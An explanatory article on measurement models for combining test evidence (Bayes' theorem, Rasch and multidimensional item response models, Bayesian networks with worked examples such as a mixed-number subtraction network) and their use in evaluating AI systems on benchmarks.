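# Bayesian networks and multidimensional item response models for combining evidence across tasks

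## What does it mean to accumulate evidence about an examinee's abilities?

A measurement model is a statistical model that converts test results into estimates of something that can't be observed directly, such as a student's grasp of algebra. The simplest ones estimate a single quantity, while two larger families estimate several at once. Bayesian networks represent abilities and test results as a graph of variables linked by probabilities. Multidimensional item response models use a formula that relates the chance of success on each task to several numerical abilities. Specialists in educational testing worked out how to use both with students. People who evaluate AI systems now face much the same problem, since a system may attempt thousands of tasks of very different kinds, and its results are usually summarized as an average score. Here, an examinee is the person or system taking the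 test, and an ability is any unobserved attribute of the examinee that affects its results.

Suppose a task requires two abilities and an examinee fails it. Before the attempt, the examinee could have had both abilities, only the first, only the second, or neither. The failure makes it less likely that the examinee has both, but the other three possibilities remain. Shi, Schmucker and colleagues illustrate this in *The Knowledge Component Attribution Problem for Programming* with two students who write a short Java program. The program must run one block of code if a person's age is between 11 and 20 and a different block otherwise. One student misuses the "or" operator when writing the range, and the other swaps the two branches. Both programs fail, although the students need different lessons.

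The same ambiguity affects AI results. In abstract reasoning puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new case. Many researchers took the failures of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, as a sign of weak reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated perception from reasoning. They had a model describe each image on its own, so that the descriptions could not hint at the rule, and then had a model solve the puzzle with the help of those descriptions. On a set of cause-and-effect puzzles called ACRE, the model LLaVA-1.5 solved 22% from the images alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions, and 82.5% with descriptions by the stronger GPT-4o. Both models are old now, and the figures matter only as an illustration of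 the method.

One missing ability can also hide the lack of another. Wang and colleagues read GPT-4o's reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles and attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Working from the images, GPT-4o failed 44 puzzles, 39 through perception errors and 5 through reasoning errors. When descriptions were added, perception errors fell to 24 and reasoning errors rose to 13. Evidently, GPT-4o would have failed some of the puzzles it misperceived even if it had perceived them correctly.

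We can distinguish the explanations with more evidence of the right kind, such as the result of a task that needs perception but hardly any reasoning. Accumulating evidence means combining such results into one set of beliefs about the examinee.

### The student, evidence and task models

Evidence-centered design is a method of building tests in which the designers state what they want to infer, what would be evidence for it and which tasks would elicit that evidence. Robert Mislevy, Russell Almond and Linda Steinberg developed it in the late 1990s at Educational Testing Service in the United States (Shute, *The Essence of ECD*). *Leverage Points for Improving Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, Steinberg and colleagues, 2003) describes, with examples, the three parts of the method that matter here.

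The student model contains the abilities a test is meant to measure and the current beliefs about one examinee's level on each. For the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test, it has a single variable. For a simulation that tests dental hygienists, it has several, including medical knowledge and treatment planning. The right number of variables depends on the test's purpose. One may be enough for a pass-or-fail decision, but a tutoring program needs enough detail to choose which skill the student should practise next.

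The task model is a template for the situations in which examinees act. It specifies what they see, what tools they have and what they must produce. Designers vary its features to make tasks harder or to test a particular ability. The choice of tasks limits what anyone can conclude. Shute gives the example of Rafael Nadal, a tennis player whose record is much better on clay than on grass. An assessor who watched him on only one surface would misjudge his overall skill.

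The evidence model joins the two in two steps. Scoring rules first turn the examinee's work into observables, scored features such as pass or fail. On the GRE, a machine checks whether the chosen answer matches the key. In a web research exercise that Mislevy and colleagues also describe, software can count the sources a student opened, while human raters grade how well the student discussed their credibility. A statistical model then relates the observables to the abilities and updates the beliefs in the student model. Shute calls the scoring step evidence identification and the statistical step evidence accumulation. A benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong and reports the percentage correct also has both steps, and it accumulates evidence by averaging.

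Data become evidence only in relation to a hypothesis, by making it more or less likely, a point Mislevy (1996) takes from the evidence scholar David Schum in *Evidence and Inference in Educational Assessment*. A wrong answer on an ARC-style puzzle is strong evidence that a system cannot solve that puzzle, but much weaker evidence that it reasons badly. High scores also need careful interpretation. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that three AI reasoning models stated for such puzzles and found that the models' scores could overestimate their grasp of the underlying concepts.

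### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Test theorists usually write an ability as θ (theta). Nobody can see θ directly, so an observer can only assign a probability to each value it might take. These probabilities describe the observer's knowledge and may change with every result, even while the examinee stays the same. According to Mislevy, the early literature on test theory blurred this distinction between the observer's knowledge and the examinee's ability.

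The probabilities before a result are the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the result that actually occurred, worked out separately for each possible value of θ. The posterior is the revised set of probabilities, and Bayes' theorem gives it:

posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) ÷ total

The total is the sum of prior × likelihood over all values of θ, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

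Mislevy gives a numerical example with four possible ability levels. The observer initially considers the levels equally likely, and the examinee passes one task of medium difficulty.

| Ability θ | Prior | Likelihood of a pass | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.182 | 0.0455 | 0.09 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.378 | 0.0945 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.1555 | 0.31 |
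| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.818 | 0.2045 | 0.41 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.5, and dividing each entry by 0.5 gives the last column. After the examinee passes one task, the highest level is now the most probable, at 41%. The lowest level still has a probability of 9%, because weak examinees sometimes pass such a task.

### The item response model with one ability

The likelihoods in the table come from a formula. An item response model gives the probability that an examinee succeeds on an item, the test-maker's word for a single question or task. The simplest version bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

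P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability of success, θ is the examinee's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp(y) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power y. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and P depends only on the difference between them. When θ equals b, exp(0) is 1 and P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which success is as likely as failure.

An examinee at θ = 0.5 who attempts an item with b = 1 has a gap θ − b of −0.5, so the probability of success is P = 1/(1 + exp(0.5)) ≈ 0.378. For a stronger examinee at θ = 1.5, the gap is +0.5 and P = 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.622. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, by e.

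In the Rasch model the chance of success rises equally steeply on every item. Real items differ in this respect. On some, a small advantage in ability makes a large difference to the result, while on others luck or an irrelevant obstacle plays a bigger part. The two-parameter model adds a number a, the discrimination, to allow for that:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1, this is the Rasch formula again. With a = 2 and b = 1, the two examinees' chances of passing change from 0.378 and 0.622 to 0.269 and 0.731. A pass is now stronger evidence of high ability, because it is 2.7 times as probable at θ = 1.5 as at θ = 0.5, compared with 1.6 times under the Rasch formula. An item with a close to zero gives almost no information about θ, because strong and weak examinees pass it about equally often.

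All of this assumes a and b are known. In practice, someone has to estimate them from the results of many examinees, a step called calibration.

### Conditional independence

Suppose that the examinee in the table now attempts the harder item, with b = 1. Before any results, the observer would have put the chance of a pass at 0.31, the average over the four ability levels. After the pass on the first item the figure is 0.41. The two results are related: a pass on one makes a pass on the other more probable, since both point to a higher θ. Yet if the observer somehow knew that θ was exactly 0.5, the chance on the harder item would be 0.378 whatever had happened on the first. Conditional independence is the assumption that this holds throughout. Once the abilities are fixed, one result carries no further information about another. For two results x₁ and x₂,

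p(x₁, x₂ | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) × p(x₂ | θ)

where the vertical bar means "given".

Putting this into Bayes' theorem gives

p(θ | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(θ) × p(x₁ | θ) × p(x₂ | θ)

The sign ∝ means equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product of the first two factors on the right is proportional to the posterior after x₁, so that posterior can serve as the prior for x₂, and the observer no longer needs x₁. If the examinee fails the harder item, the observer multiplies the table's last column by the four chances of failing (0.924, 0.818, 0.622 and 0.378) and rescales. The result is 0.14, 0.26, 0.33 and 0.26, which add up to 0.99 because of rounding. Taking the two items in the opposite order gives the same numbers.

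*Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, Almond and colleagues, 2013, a reissue of a 1999 paper) describes a testing system that attaches the evidence model for the current task to the student model, updates the beliefs about the examinee, and detaches the evidence model before the next task arrives. The same scheme works when the student model includes several linked skills. It also lets a computerised test use the results so far to choose the next item, which is the one expected to leave the least uncertainty about θ.

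Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the results are independent given the abilities in the student model. If a system fails ten picture puzzles because it misreads the pictures, but the student model contains only reasoning, the failures share a cause that the model omits. Multiplying their likelihoods then counts one weakness ten times, and the posterior is both wrong and confident. Adding perception to the model may make the results independent given the two abilities. Mislevy quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote that conditional independence is "not a grace of nature for which we must wait passively" and that people create it by inventing intermediate variables, as doctors do when they name a syndrome that explains why symptoms occur together.

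Educational test developers do much of the work of making tasks independent before anyone sits the exam. Mislevy and colleagues, in their paper on Bayes nets, note that independence across tasks generally requires careful study of the domain and tasks designed accordingly. They also allow for dependence among scores from the same task, which test theorists call local dependence. AI benchmarks that different groups wrote for different purposes have had no such preparation, so the assumption that they are independent needs to be checked against the data.

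### When an average is enough

The Rasch model also shows when all this apparatus adds little to an average. Write xⱼ = 1 for a pass on item j and 0 for a failure, and let r be the number of passes. Multiplying the Rasch probabilities for all the items gives

likelihood(θ) = exp(rθ) × exp(−Σ xⱼbⱼ) ÷ Π(1 + exp(θ − bⱼ))

where Σ adds over the items and Π multiplies over them. The second factor does not involve θ, so it cancels when the observer rescales the posterior. The divisor depends on which items the examinee attempted and is the same however the attempts turned out. Only r is left to carry information from the results. Two examinees who attempt the same items and pass the same number get identical posteriors, even if they passed different ones. In the example above, an examinee who failed the easier item and passed the harder would also end at 0.14, 0.26, 0.33 and 0.26. If the Rasch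 model holds and everyone takes the same test, ranking examinees by average score is the same as ranking them by estimated ability. The model then adds a statement of how uncertain the estimate is, and no new order.

Each condition can fail. If items differ in discrimination, the relevant total is the weighted sum Σ aⱼxⱼ, in which passing a more discriminating item counts for more. If examinees attempt different items, those with the same average score may differ in ability. And if the tasks draw on two abilities that do not vary together, no single total can describe the examinee.

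Benchmark designers may adopt the average without asking whether these conditions hold. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts evidence-centered design to AI benchmarks and applies it to the papers that introduced BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, three well-known sets of language tasks. Where those papers justified their metrics or their way of combining scores at all, they mostly cited standard practice or earlier work. Three benchmarks are a small sample, and Liu and colleagues did not look at the projects' websites or code.

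Mislevy and colleagues note in *Leverage Points* that dividing abilities more finely makes the estimate of each less accurate, and that the gain from dividing them shrinks as the abilities become more highly correlated. Whether a finer division is worthwhile depends on the tasks and the examinees. When does an evaluator learn more from a measurement model than from the average score, given the mixed results that AI systems produce?

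## How does a Bayesian network update beliefs about several skills at once?

When tasks draw on several abilities, a Bayesian network assigns a probability to each combination of abilities. Networks for educational tests often treat each ability as a skill the student either has or lacks, so two skills give four combinations. Each task result makes some combinations more probable and others less. The probability that the student has a particular skill is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that include it.

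### Nodes, arrows and probability tables

The network is a graph in which each node represents a variable, which may be an unobservable skill or an observable result such as a pass or a failure. An arrow from one node, called the parent, to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the parent. In a test, arrows normally run from skills to results, since having a skill makes success more likely. The observer usually has to reason in the opposite direction, from a result to the skills that might explain it, using Bayes' theorem.

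A conditional probability table gives the strength of the dependence. It has one row for each combination of the parents' values, and each row contains the probabilities of the node's own values. Here is such a table for a task that requires two skills, A and B:

| Skill A | Skill B | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.8 |

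No entry is 0 or 1, because skilled students sometimes slip and unskilled ones sometimes guess correctly. A node without parents has only a prior. If A and B have no parents and X is the result of the task, the joint distribution of all three variables is

p(A, B, X) = p(A) × p(B) × p(X | A, B)

The joint distribution of a larger network is also the product of each node's probability given its parents.

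The task in the table is conjunctive, meaning success requires all of its skills. *Modeling conditional probabilities in complex educational assessments* (Mislevy, Almond and colleagues, 2002) also allows for disjunctive tasks, where any one of the skills is enough, and compensatory tasks, where strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. All three kinds of task have the same graph and differ only in the numbers in the table.

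A table can also contain patterns that the Rasch formula cannot reproduce. Mislevy gives the example of children predicting which way a balance beam will tip. In some problems, one side has more weight, the other has its weights further from the centre, and the heavier side goes down. Children at an early stage of reasoning consider only the weights, so they get these problems right 97% of the time, but for the wrong reason. Two stages later, children know that distance matters but not how to combine it with weight, and their chance of a correct answer is only 33%. At the final stage it is 94%. Under the Rasch formula, a more able examinee has a better chance on every item, so these problems would look like bad items, whereas in the network they help to show how a child is thinking.

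The drawback of this freedom is that tables grow quickly. A task that depends on four skills with three levels each needs a table with 81 rows. Yan, Zapata and Almond (2021), in *Bayesian Networks in Educational Assessment*, warn that large tables have too many entries for experts to supply comfortably, and that some combinations of skills may be rare in the population. A rule such as "success requires every skill" avoids the problem because two numbers are enough to fill the whole table.

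### Attaching a task, absorbing its result and detaching it

The testing system that Mislevy and colleagues describe in their paper on Bayes nets stores skills and tasks separately. The student model is a small network of the skills alone. Each task has an evidence fragment, which contains its observables, their probability tables and pointers to the skills they depend on. This lets the system attach one task at a time to the student model, update beliefs about the skills from the result, and then detach the task.

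The system can safely discard a used fragment only if conditional independence holds. The National Research Council's *Knowing What Students Know* (2001) describes this assumption as a decision about which aspects of a situation to model and which to ignore. If two tasks share a feature missing from the student model, such as an unfamiliar diagram, the system keeps no record of that feature after discarding the first task's fragment.

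An example with two skills is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose skills A and B are independent and each has a prior probability of 0.5, so each of the four combinations starts at 0.25. The first task requires both skills and uses the probabilities in the table above. The second requires only A, and an examinee passes it with probability 0.9 if they have A and 0.2 if they don't. The examinee fails the first task and passes the second.

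| Skills | Prior | Chance of failing the joint task | After the failure | Chance of passing the A-only task | After the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| A only | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| B only | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

For the failure, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.025, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.625, gives the fourth column. The probability of skill A is now 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, and skill B has the same value. The failure lowers both equally because it doesn't show which skill is missing.

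The pass on the second task raises the probability of A to 0.08 + 0.64 = 0.72. It also lowers the probability of B to 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22, although the second task does not involve B. If the examinee has A, a lack of A cannot explain the earlier failure, so a lack of B becomes the most likely explanation. The 0.08 in the first row is the probability that the examinee has both skills and slipped.

The order of the tasks does not affect the final probabilities, but it does affect when B changes. If the A-only task comes first, passing it raises A to 0.82 and leaves B at 0.5. Failing the joint task then lowers A to 0.72 and B to 0.22.

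An examinee who failed the joint task and then passed the A-only task has an average score of 50%. Someone who failed the joint task and then passed a task requiring only B would have the same average, but the network would give this person a probability of 0.22 for A and 0.72 for B. The first examinee needs lessons in B, and the second needs lessons in A. The average can also hide differences between examinees who took the same two tasks. Someone who passed the joint task and failed the A-only one would end with A at 0.26 and B at 0.58, but the Rasch model would not distinguish this examinee from the one who did the reverse.

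### A network for subtracting mixed numbers

Mislevy and colleagues applied the method to answers that Kikumi Tatsuoka, a researcher on the diagnosis of errors in arithmetic, had collected from middle-school students. The students subtracted fractions and mixed numbers such as 4 5/7. The network covers 325 students who appeared to separate each mixed number into its whole and fractional parts and subtract the parts in turn. It contains five skills:

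- Skill 1: subtracting simple fractions
- Skill 2: simplifying a fraction or mixed number
- Skill 3: separating the whole number from the fraction
- Skill 4: borrowing one from the whole number
- Skill 5: converting a whole number to a fraction

A Q-matrix is a table that marks which abilities each task requires. The fifteen items in this test fall into six patterns, each with its own evidence model. The table below has one row per pattern instead of one per item. The last column gives the results of Mislevy and colleagues' example student.

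| Example item | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Number of items | Student's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/7 − 4/7 | ✓ | | | | | 2 | 2 |
| 11/8 − 1/8 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 1 | 0 |
| 4 5/7 − 1 4/7 | ✓ | | ✓ | | | 3 | 2 |
| 7 3/5 − 4/5 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 5 | 4 |
| 2 − 1/3 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 | 2 |
| 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 1 | 0 |

Every item is conjunctive, so its table needs only two numbers, the chance of a correct answer from a student who has all the required skills and the chance from a student who lacks at least one. Mislevy and colleagues started with guesses of about 0.8 and 0.2, then used the students' answers to revise them for each item.

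The student model also has arrows between the skills, drawn in the usual order of teaching. Skill 2 depends on skill 1, and skill 5 depends on how many of skills 1 and 2 a student has. Earlier analyses showed that skill 3 is a prerequisite for skill 4, so the network combines the two in one variable with three levels: neither skill, skill 3 alone, or both. This variable depends on how many of the other three skills the student has. The prerequisite reduces the possible combinations of skills from 32 to 24.

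Because of this structure, the network needs only 44 separate probabilities, 14 for the student model and 30 for the items. A single table of every combination of skills and results would have 786,432 entries.

The example student got 10 of the 15 items right. These are the probabilities of each skill before and after the network absorbed the answers:

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subtract simple fractions | .883 | .999 |
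| 2. Simplify | .618 | .056 |
| 3. Separate whole number and fraction | .937 | .995 |
| 4. Borrow one | .406 | .702 |
| 5. Convert a whole number | .355 | .561 |

All ten correct answers were on items that require skill 1, so its probability is almost 1. The student missed both items that require skill 2, and the odds on that skill went from about 1.6 to 1 in favour to 17 to 1 against. Correct answers on other items made it much less likely that other missing skills caused these two failures, as the pass on the A-only task did in the smaller example. The answers on skills 4 and 5 were mixed, so the network's estimates for them are less certain.

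A teacher who saw only a score of 67% would not know to review simplification with this student. But the diagnosis depends heavily on two wrong answers. If skilled students slip on those two items more often than the network assumes, the probability of .056 is too low. More items requiring skill 2 would make the diagnosis more reliable.

The people who write a Q-matrix can make mistakes. Choi and Mislevy (2022), in *Evidence centered design framework and dynamic bayesian network for modeling learning progression*, compared experts' judgments with the answers of 1,450 students on a computer-networking course. The experts had assigned each of 26 tasks to the skill level at which students should start to pass it. On one task that behaved as expected, the chance of success was 17% at the lowest of four levels and between 76% and 84% at the other three. The students' answers were consistent with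 the experts' judgments on 18 tasks. Five others did not separate the levels clearly, and three seemed to belong at a different level. After seeing these results, the experts moved only one task and attributed the other discrepancies to confusing wrong options or to questions that needed only simple recall.

A Q-matrix also assumes a particular way of solving each task. Some students in Tatsuoka's data used another method, converting mixed numbers to improper fractions before subtracting. Mislevy notes that 7 2/3 − 5 1/3 is easier when a student subtracts the whole numbers and fractions separately, while 2 1/3 − 1 2/3 is easier with conversion. An earlier network of his covers both methods by adding a node for the method the student uses. A student who gets the first kind of item right and the second kind wrong probably separates the parts, but a model with one overall ability would treat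 that pattern as noise.

### When one skill is evidence about another

In the two-skill example, A and B were independent at the start, and only the joint task connected them. An arrow between skills connects them before any testing. Suppose that 80% of people who have A also have B, compared with 20% of those who lack A. Half of all people still have B. If an examinee now passes an A-only task, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.82, as before, and the probability of B rises from 0.5 to 0.69. B rises even though no task has required it, because the two skills usually occur together.

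Such links are valuable when a test has few tasks for each skill. *Bayesian networks* (Almond, Shute and colleagues, 2009) describes an experimental mathematics test called ACED. Its student model for geometric sequences is a tree, with overall skill at the top and narrower skills, such as finding the common ratio, below it. Each skill can be low, medium or high. An expert set the strength of the links by judging how closely each skill correlates with the one above it. Each of the 63 tasks depends on a single skill, so its result can affect beliefs about the other skills only through the tree.

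For each skill, the network gives the probabilities that a student is at the low, medium or high level. Almond and colleagues consider several ways to turn these into a score. A teacher might want the probability that the student is at least at the medium level, or the probability of high minus the probability of low. Reporting only the most probable level is easier to understand, but it hides how uncertain the classification is. The profiles can still show differences between students of similar overall skill. For example, one student in the trial seemed to do better than such peers at problems presented in tables.

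The links make the estimates less accurate for an examinee whose skills don't follow the usual pattern. Suppose an examinee has A but not B, fails the joint task and passes the A-only task. With independent skills, the network gave A without B a probability of 0.64. With the 80% and 20% link, it gives only 0.38, because the link makes it more likely that the examinee has neither skill and passed the A-only task by luck. If the examinee repeats both results on similar tasks, the probability of A without B rises to 0.76, compared with 0.90 without the link. Further evidence can correct the estimate, but this examinee needs more of it than a typical one does. On a short test with a pass mark, that may be unfair, even if the link makes the estimates more accurate for the group as a whole.

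Mislevy shows how an inference can be right on average and wrong for an individual. In his example, a student writes about a book in a foreign language and receives a middling grade. Knowing the book makes the task much easier, so the same work is more impressive from a student who doesn't know it. The chance that the student reads at the highest of four levels is 17% if the observer knows that the student is familiar with the book, and 57% if the student is unfamiliar with it. Now suppose the observer has only the student's word, and 15% of students who know the book deny it. For students who say they don't know the book, the network gives 47%. This figure is correct for the group, but far too high for those who actually know the book and slightly too low for those who don't. Mislevy notes that any student could raise their estimate by claiming not to know the book.

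Links between skills also make these networks harder to apply to AI systems. The arrows in the subtraction network follow the order in which schools teach the skills, and its probabilities come from student data. An AI system need not acquire skills in that order, so it could well be an unusual examinee for such a network.

More evidence cannot help if the model gives the student's true combination of skills a probability of zero. The subtraction network does this for a student who can borrow but cannot separate the whole number from the fraction. Multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero, so no set of answers could identify such a student. The network would divide the probability among the 24 permitted combinations, and might give one of them a high probability.

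Mislevy describes two remedies. The first, from Kentaro Yamamoto, adds a catch-all class to the possible types of examinee. This class describes people only by their overall tendency to answer correctly, and it becomes more probable when an examinee's answers resemble none of the specific types. The second is a misfit index, which measures how surprising an examinee's results are even under the model's best description of that person. A high value is a reason to look more closely at the person's work, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

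### Exact updating and the limits on attaching tasks

When every variable has a limited number of values, the observer can find the posterior exactly by multiplying and adding, as in the two-skill table. But listing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of skills grows. Twenty skills with three levels each have about 3.5 billion combinations. Continuous abilities usually need numerical approximation.

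Exact algorithms avoid the full list by dividing the network into small overlapping groups of variables, called cliques. For example, if three skills form a chain, with an arrow from A to B and another from B to C, then A is related to C only through B. One table for A and B and another for B and C therefore contain all the necessary information. Suppose that A has a prior of 0.5 and that both links have the 80% and 20% strengths used earlier. A pass on an A-only task raises A to 0.82. The algorithm updates the first table, adds up its entries to get a new probability of 0.69 for B, and adjusts the second table to match. The adjusted table gives 0.61 for C, since the effect weakens at each step along the chain.

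A join tree arranges these groups so that results pass between them correctly. In a tree-shaped student model with 20 skills, each with three levels, the groups can be the 19 pairs of skills connected by arrows. Each pair needs 9 entries, so the tables have 171 entries in total instead of 3.5 billion.

A task that requires both A and C can disrupt this arrangement. If the examinee fails it, they are unlikely to have both skills, even if the observer already knows whether they have B. Neither table can represent this relationship between A and C. *A Note on Knowledge-Based Model Construction in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, Almond and Steinberg, 1998) uses the term conformability for the match between student model and fragment that allows evidence to pass coherently. The later paper on Bayes nets by Mislevy and colleagues describes a way to guarantee conformability. Before testing begins,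 the designers connect every pair of skills that a single task might require. In the chain, they would connect A and C and use one table for all three skills.

This solution makes the groups larger. A task that requires ten skills with three levels each puts all ten in one table with 59,049 entries. Several broad tasks with overlapping requirements can produce even larger groups. Exact updating is therefore harder for a test made of long tasks that each draw on many skills than for one that covers the same skills with narrow tasks.

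Larger networks may require approximation. Mislevy and colleagues were considering ways of attaching fragments that would be less accurate but more flexible. In the two-skill example, suppose a crude approximation keeps only the separate probabilities of 0.36 for A and 0.36 for B after the failure on the joint task, and treats the skills as independent. It would then give the examinee a 0.13 chance of having both skills, when the correct figure is 0.04. After the examinee passes the A-only task, it would correctly raise A to 0.72 but leave B at 0.36, when the exact answer is 0.22. The approximation loses the information that the two skills are competing explanations for one failure, which was the network's main advantage over separate scores.

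### Abilities that change between tasks

So far the skills have stayed fixed, but students learn, sometimes during the test if it gives feedback. A dynamic Bayesian network allows for this by including a copy of the student model for each occasion. An arrow connects each ability to the same ability on the next occasion, and a transition table gives the probability of each possible change.

Suppose that the examinee with a 0.22 probability of having skill B now takes a lesson that teaches B to 30% of the students who lack it, and that nobody forgets the skill. The new probability is 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.45. It rises without a new task result because the examinee may have learned B from the lesson. The network then uses 0.45 as the prior when it updates on the next result. Later results also revise beliefs about earlier occasions. For example, strong results soon after the lesson raise the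 probability that the examinee already had B before the lesson.

Choi and Mislevy built a dynamic network for the computer-networking course. It models one ability, the student's understanding of internet addresses, with four levels from novice to advanced. The students attempted 17 of the 26 tasks on one occasion and the other nine about a month later. According to the estimated transition table, a student at level 3 on the first occasion had a 48% chance of staying at that level and a 52% chance of reaching level 4 by the second.

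One student answered 11 of the first 17 tasks correctly and was most probably at level 3. From these answers alone, the network estimated that a month later the student would be at level 4 with probability 0.51, level 3 with probability 0.44 and level 2 with probability 0.05. Choi and Mislevy suggest that students with low predictions could get extra practice before moving on.

Their transition table gives zero probability to any move to a lower level. They report that the data were consistent with this assumption, but call it a strong constraint and leave other patterns of change to later studies. Under this constraint, the model can only account for a student's forgetting as a slip on the second exam or as a sign that the student was never at the higher level.

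## How do item response models handle several continuous abilities?

The subtraction network treats each skill as something a student either has or lacks. Many abilities come in degrees, and a multidimensional item response model gives each one its own numerical scale. With two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, an examinee's values form a point on a plane, and the model gives the chance of success on an item at every point.

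### Compensatory and non-compensatory items

The compensatory model replaces the single ability in the two-parameter formula with a weighted sum of abilities:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

The weights a₁ and a₂ are discriminations, which determine how strongly each ability affects the result. A higher intercept d makes the item easier. With one ability, d equals −ab, so this is the earlier formula in different notation.

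Only the sum matters here, so enough strength in one ability can make up for any weakness in the other. The non-compensatory model multiplies one logistic term per ability instead. It dates from a 1978 paper by J. B. Sympson, as Briggs notes in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, a course chapter on fitting these models:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a₁(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a₂(θ₂ − b₂)))

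Each ability has its own difficulty, b₁ or b₂. Neither term is greater than 1, so their product can't exceed the smaller one. The table compares the formulas when all weights are 1 and the difficulties and intercept are 0.

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

An examinee with abilities of 2 and −2 has an even chance of success under the compensatory model, because the two abilities cancel out. Under the non-compensatory model, the chance is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.10. Raising the stronger ability from 2 to 6 makes success almost certain under the compensatory model but hardly changes the chance under the non-compensatory model.

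The name "non-compensatory" is slightly misleading, because a gain in one ability can still offset a loss in another. In the product formula, if θ₂ falls from 0 to −0.5, a rise in θ₁ from 0 to about 0.67 restores the original 0.25 chance of success. Van der Linden proves in *On Compensation in Multidimensional Response Modeling* (2011) that a model allows such compensation if and only if it is monotone, meaning that the chance of success rises with each ability. Briggs therefore prefers the term "partially compensatory".

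It may not be possible to tell from test results which formula is right, because the fitted models differ most for examinees who are strong in one ability and weak in the other, and such examinees are rare when the abilities are closely correlated. Most applied work uses the compensatory model, but it could be a poor choice for picture puzzles, where a system that misreads the picture can't make up for it with good reasoning.

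### Which abilities each item measures

Mark Reckase, who did much to develop the compensatory model, summarises an item as an arrow on the plane of abilities, pointing in the direction in which the chance of success rises fastest. Briggs gives an example with weights of 0.55 and 0.30 and an intercept of −0.88. The item's overall discrimination is √(0.55² + 0.30²) = 0.63. Its overall difficulty is 0.88 ÷ 0.63 = 1.40, the distance from the origin to the line on which success is as likely as failure. The arrow lies 29 degrees from the axis of the first ability and 61 degrees from the second, so the item mainly measures the first.

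In a between-item test, each item measures exactly one ability, so every arrow lies along an axis. Test theorists call this simple structure. A within-item test includes items that draw on several abilities. For example, *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests* (Ackerman, Gierl and Walker, 2003) describes a 35-item mathematics test from the Canadian province of Alberta. Two experienced reviewers judged that every item measured general mathematical ability and that six of them also measured spatial ability.

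Levy (2012) argues in *Psychometric Advances, Opportunities, and Challenges for Simulation-Based Assessment* that almost all tests involve several abilities in this sense, because people combine different kinds of knowledge to solve a problem. One scale may still be adequate if the purpose is to rank examinees on a broad ability and all the items need a similar mixture. Briggs cites Reckase and a colleague's rule of thumb that a single score is defensible if no item's arrow points more than about 21.8 degrees from the test's overall direction.

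Reckase's model estimates the weights from the results. The alternative is for the designers to set them in advance, as Adams, Wilson and Wang (1997) do in *The multidimensional random coefficients multinomial logit model*, which extends the Rasch model to several abilities. For items marked pass or fail, their formula amounts to

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁θ₁ + s₂θ₂ − δ)))

The designers usually set each s to 1 if the item measures that ability and 0 if it doesn't, so the values of s form a Q-matrix. They then estimate only the difficulty δ from the results. If answers can receive more than two grades, the designers assign every grade a score on each ability. Many existing models are special cases of this one, including the ordinary Rasch model and models for partly correct answers or repeated testing.

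### Updating beliefs about correlated abilities

The usual prior for several abilities is a multivariate normal distribution. It gives each ability a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and variance, and each pair of abilities a correlation. If x is the examinee's set of results, Bayes' theorem gives

p(θ₁, θ₂ | x) ∝ p(θ₁, θ₂) × Π Pⱼ(θ₁, θ₂)

where Π multiplies over the items, and Pⱼ is the chance of a pass on item j if the examinee passed it and the chance of a failure otherwise. The product of a normal distribution and logistic terms has no simple formula. A computer can instead evaluate it at a grid of points and rescale, as in the earlier table with four ability levels. Evaluators often report the posterior mean of each ability, which is the average over the grid, weighted by probability.

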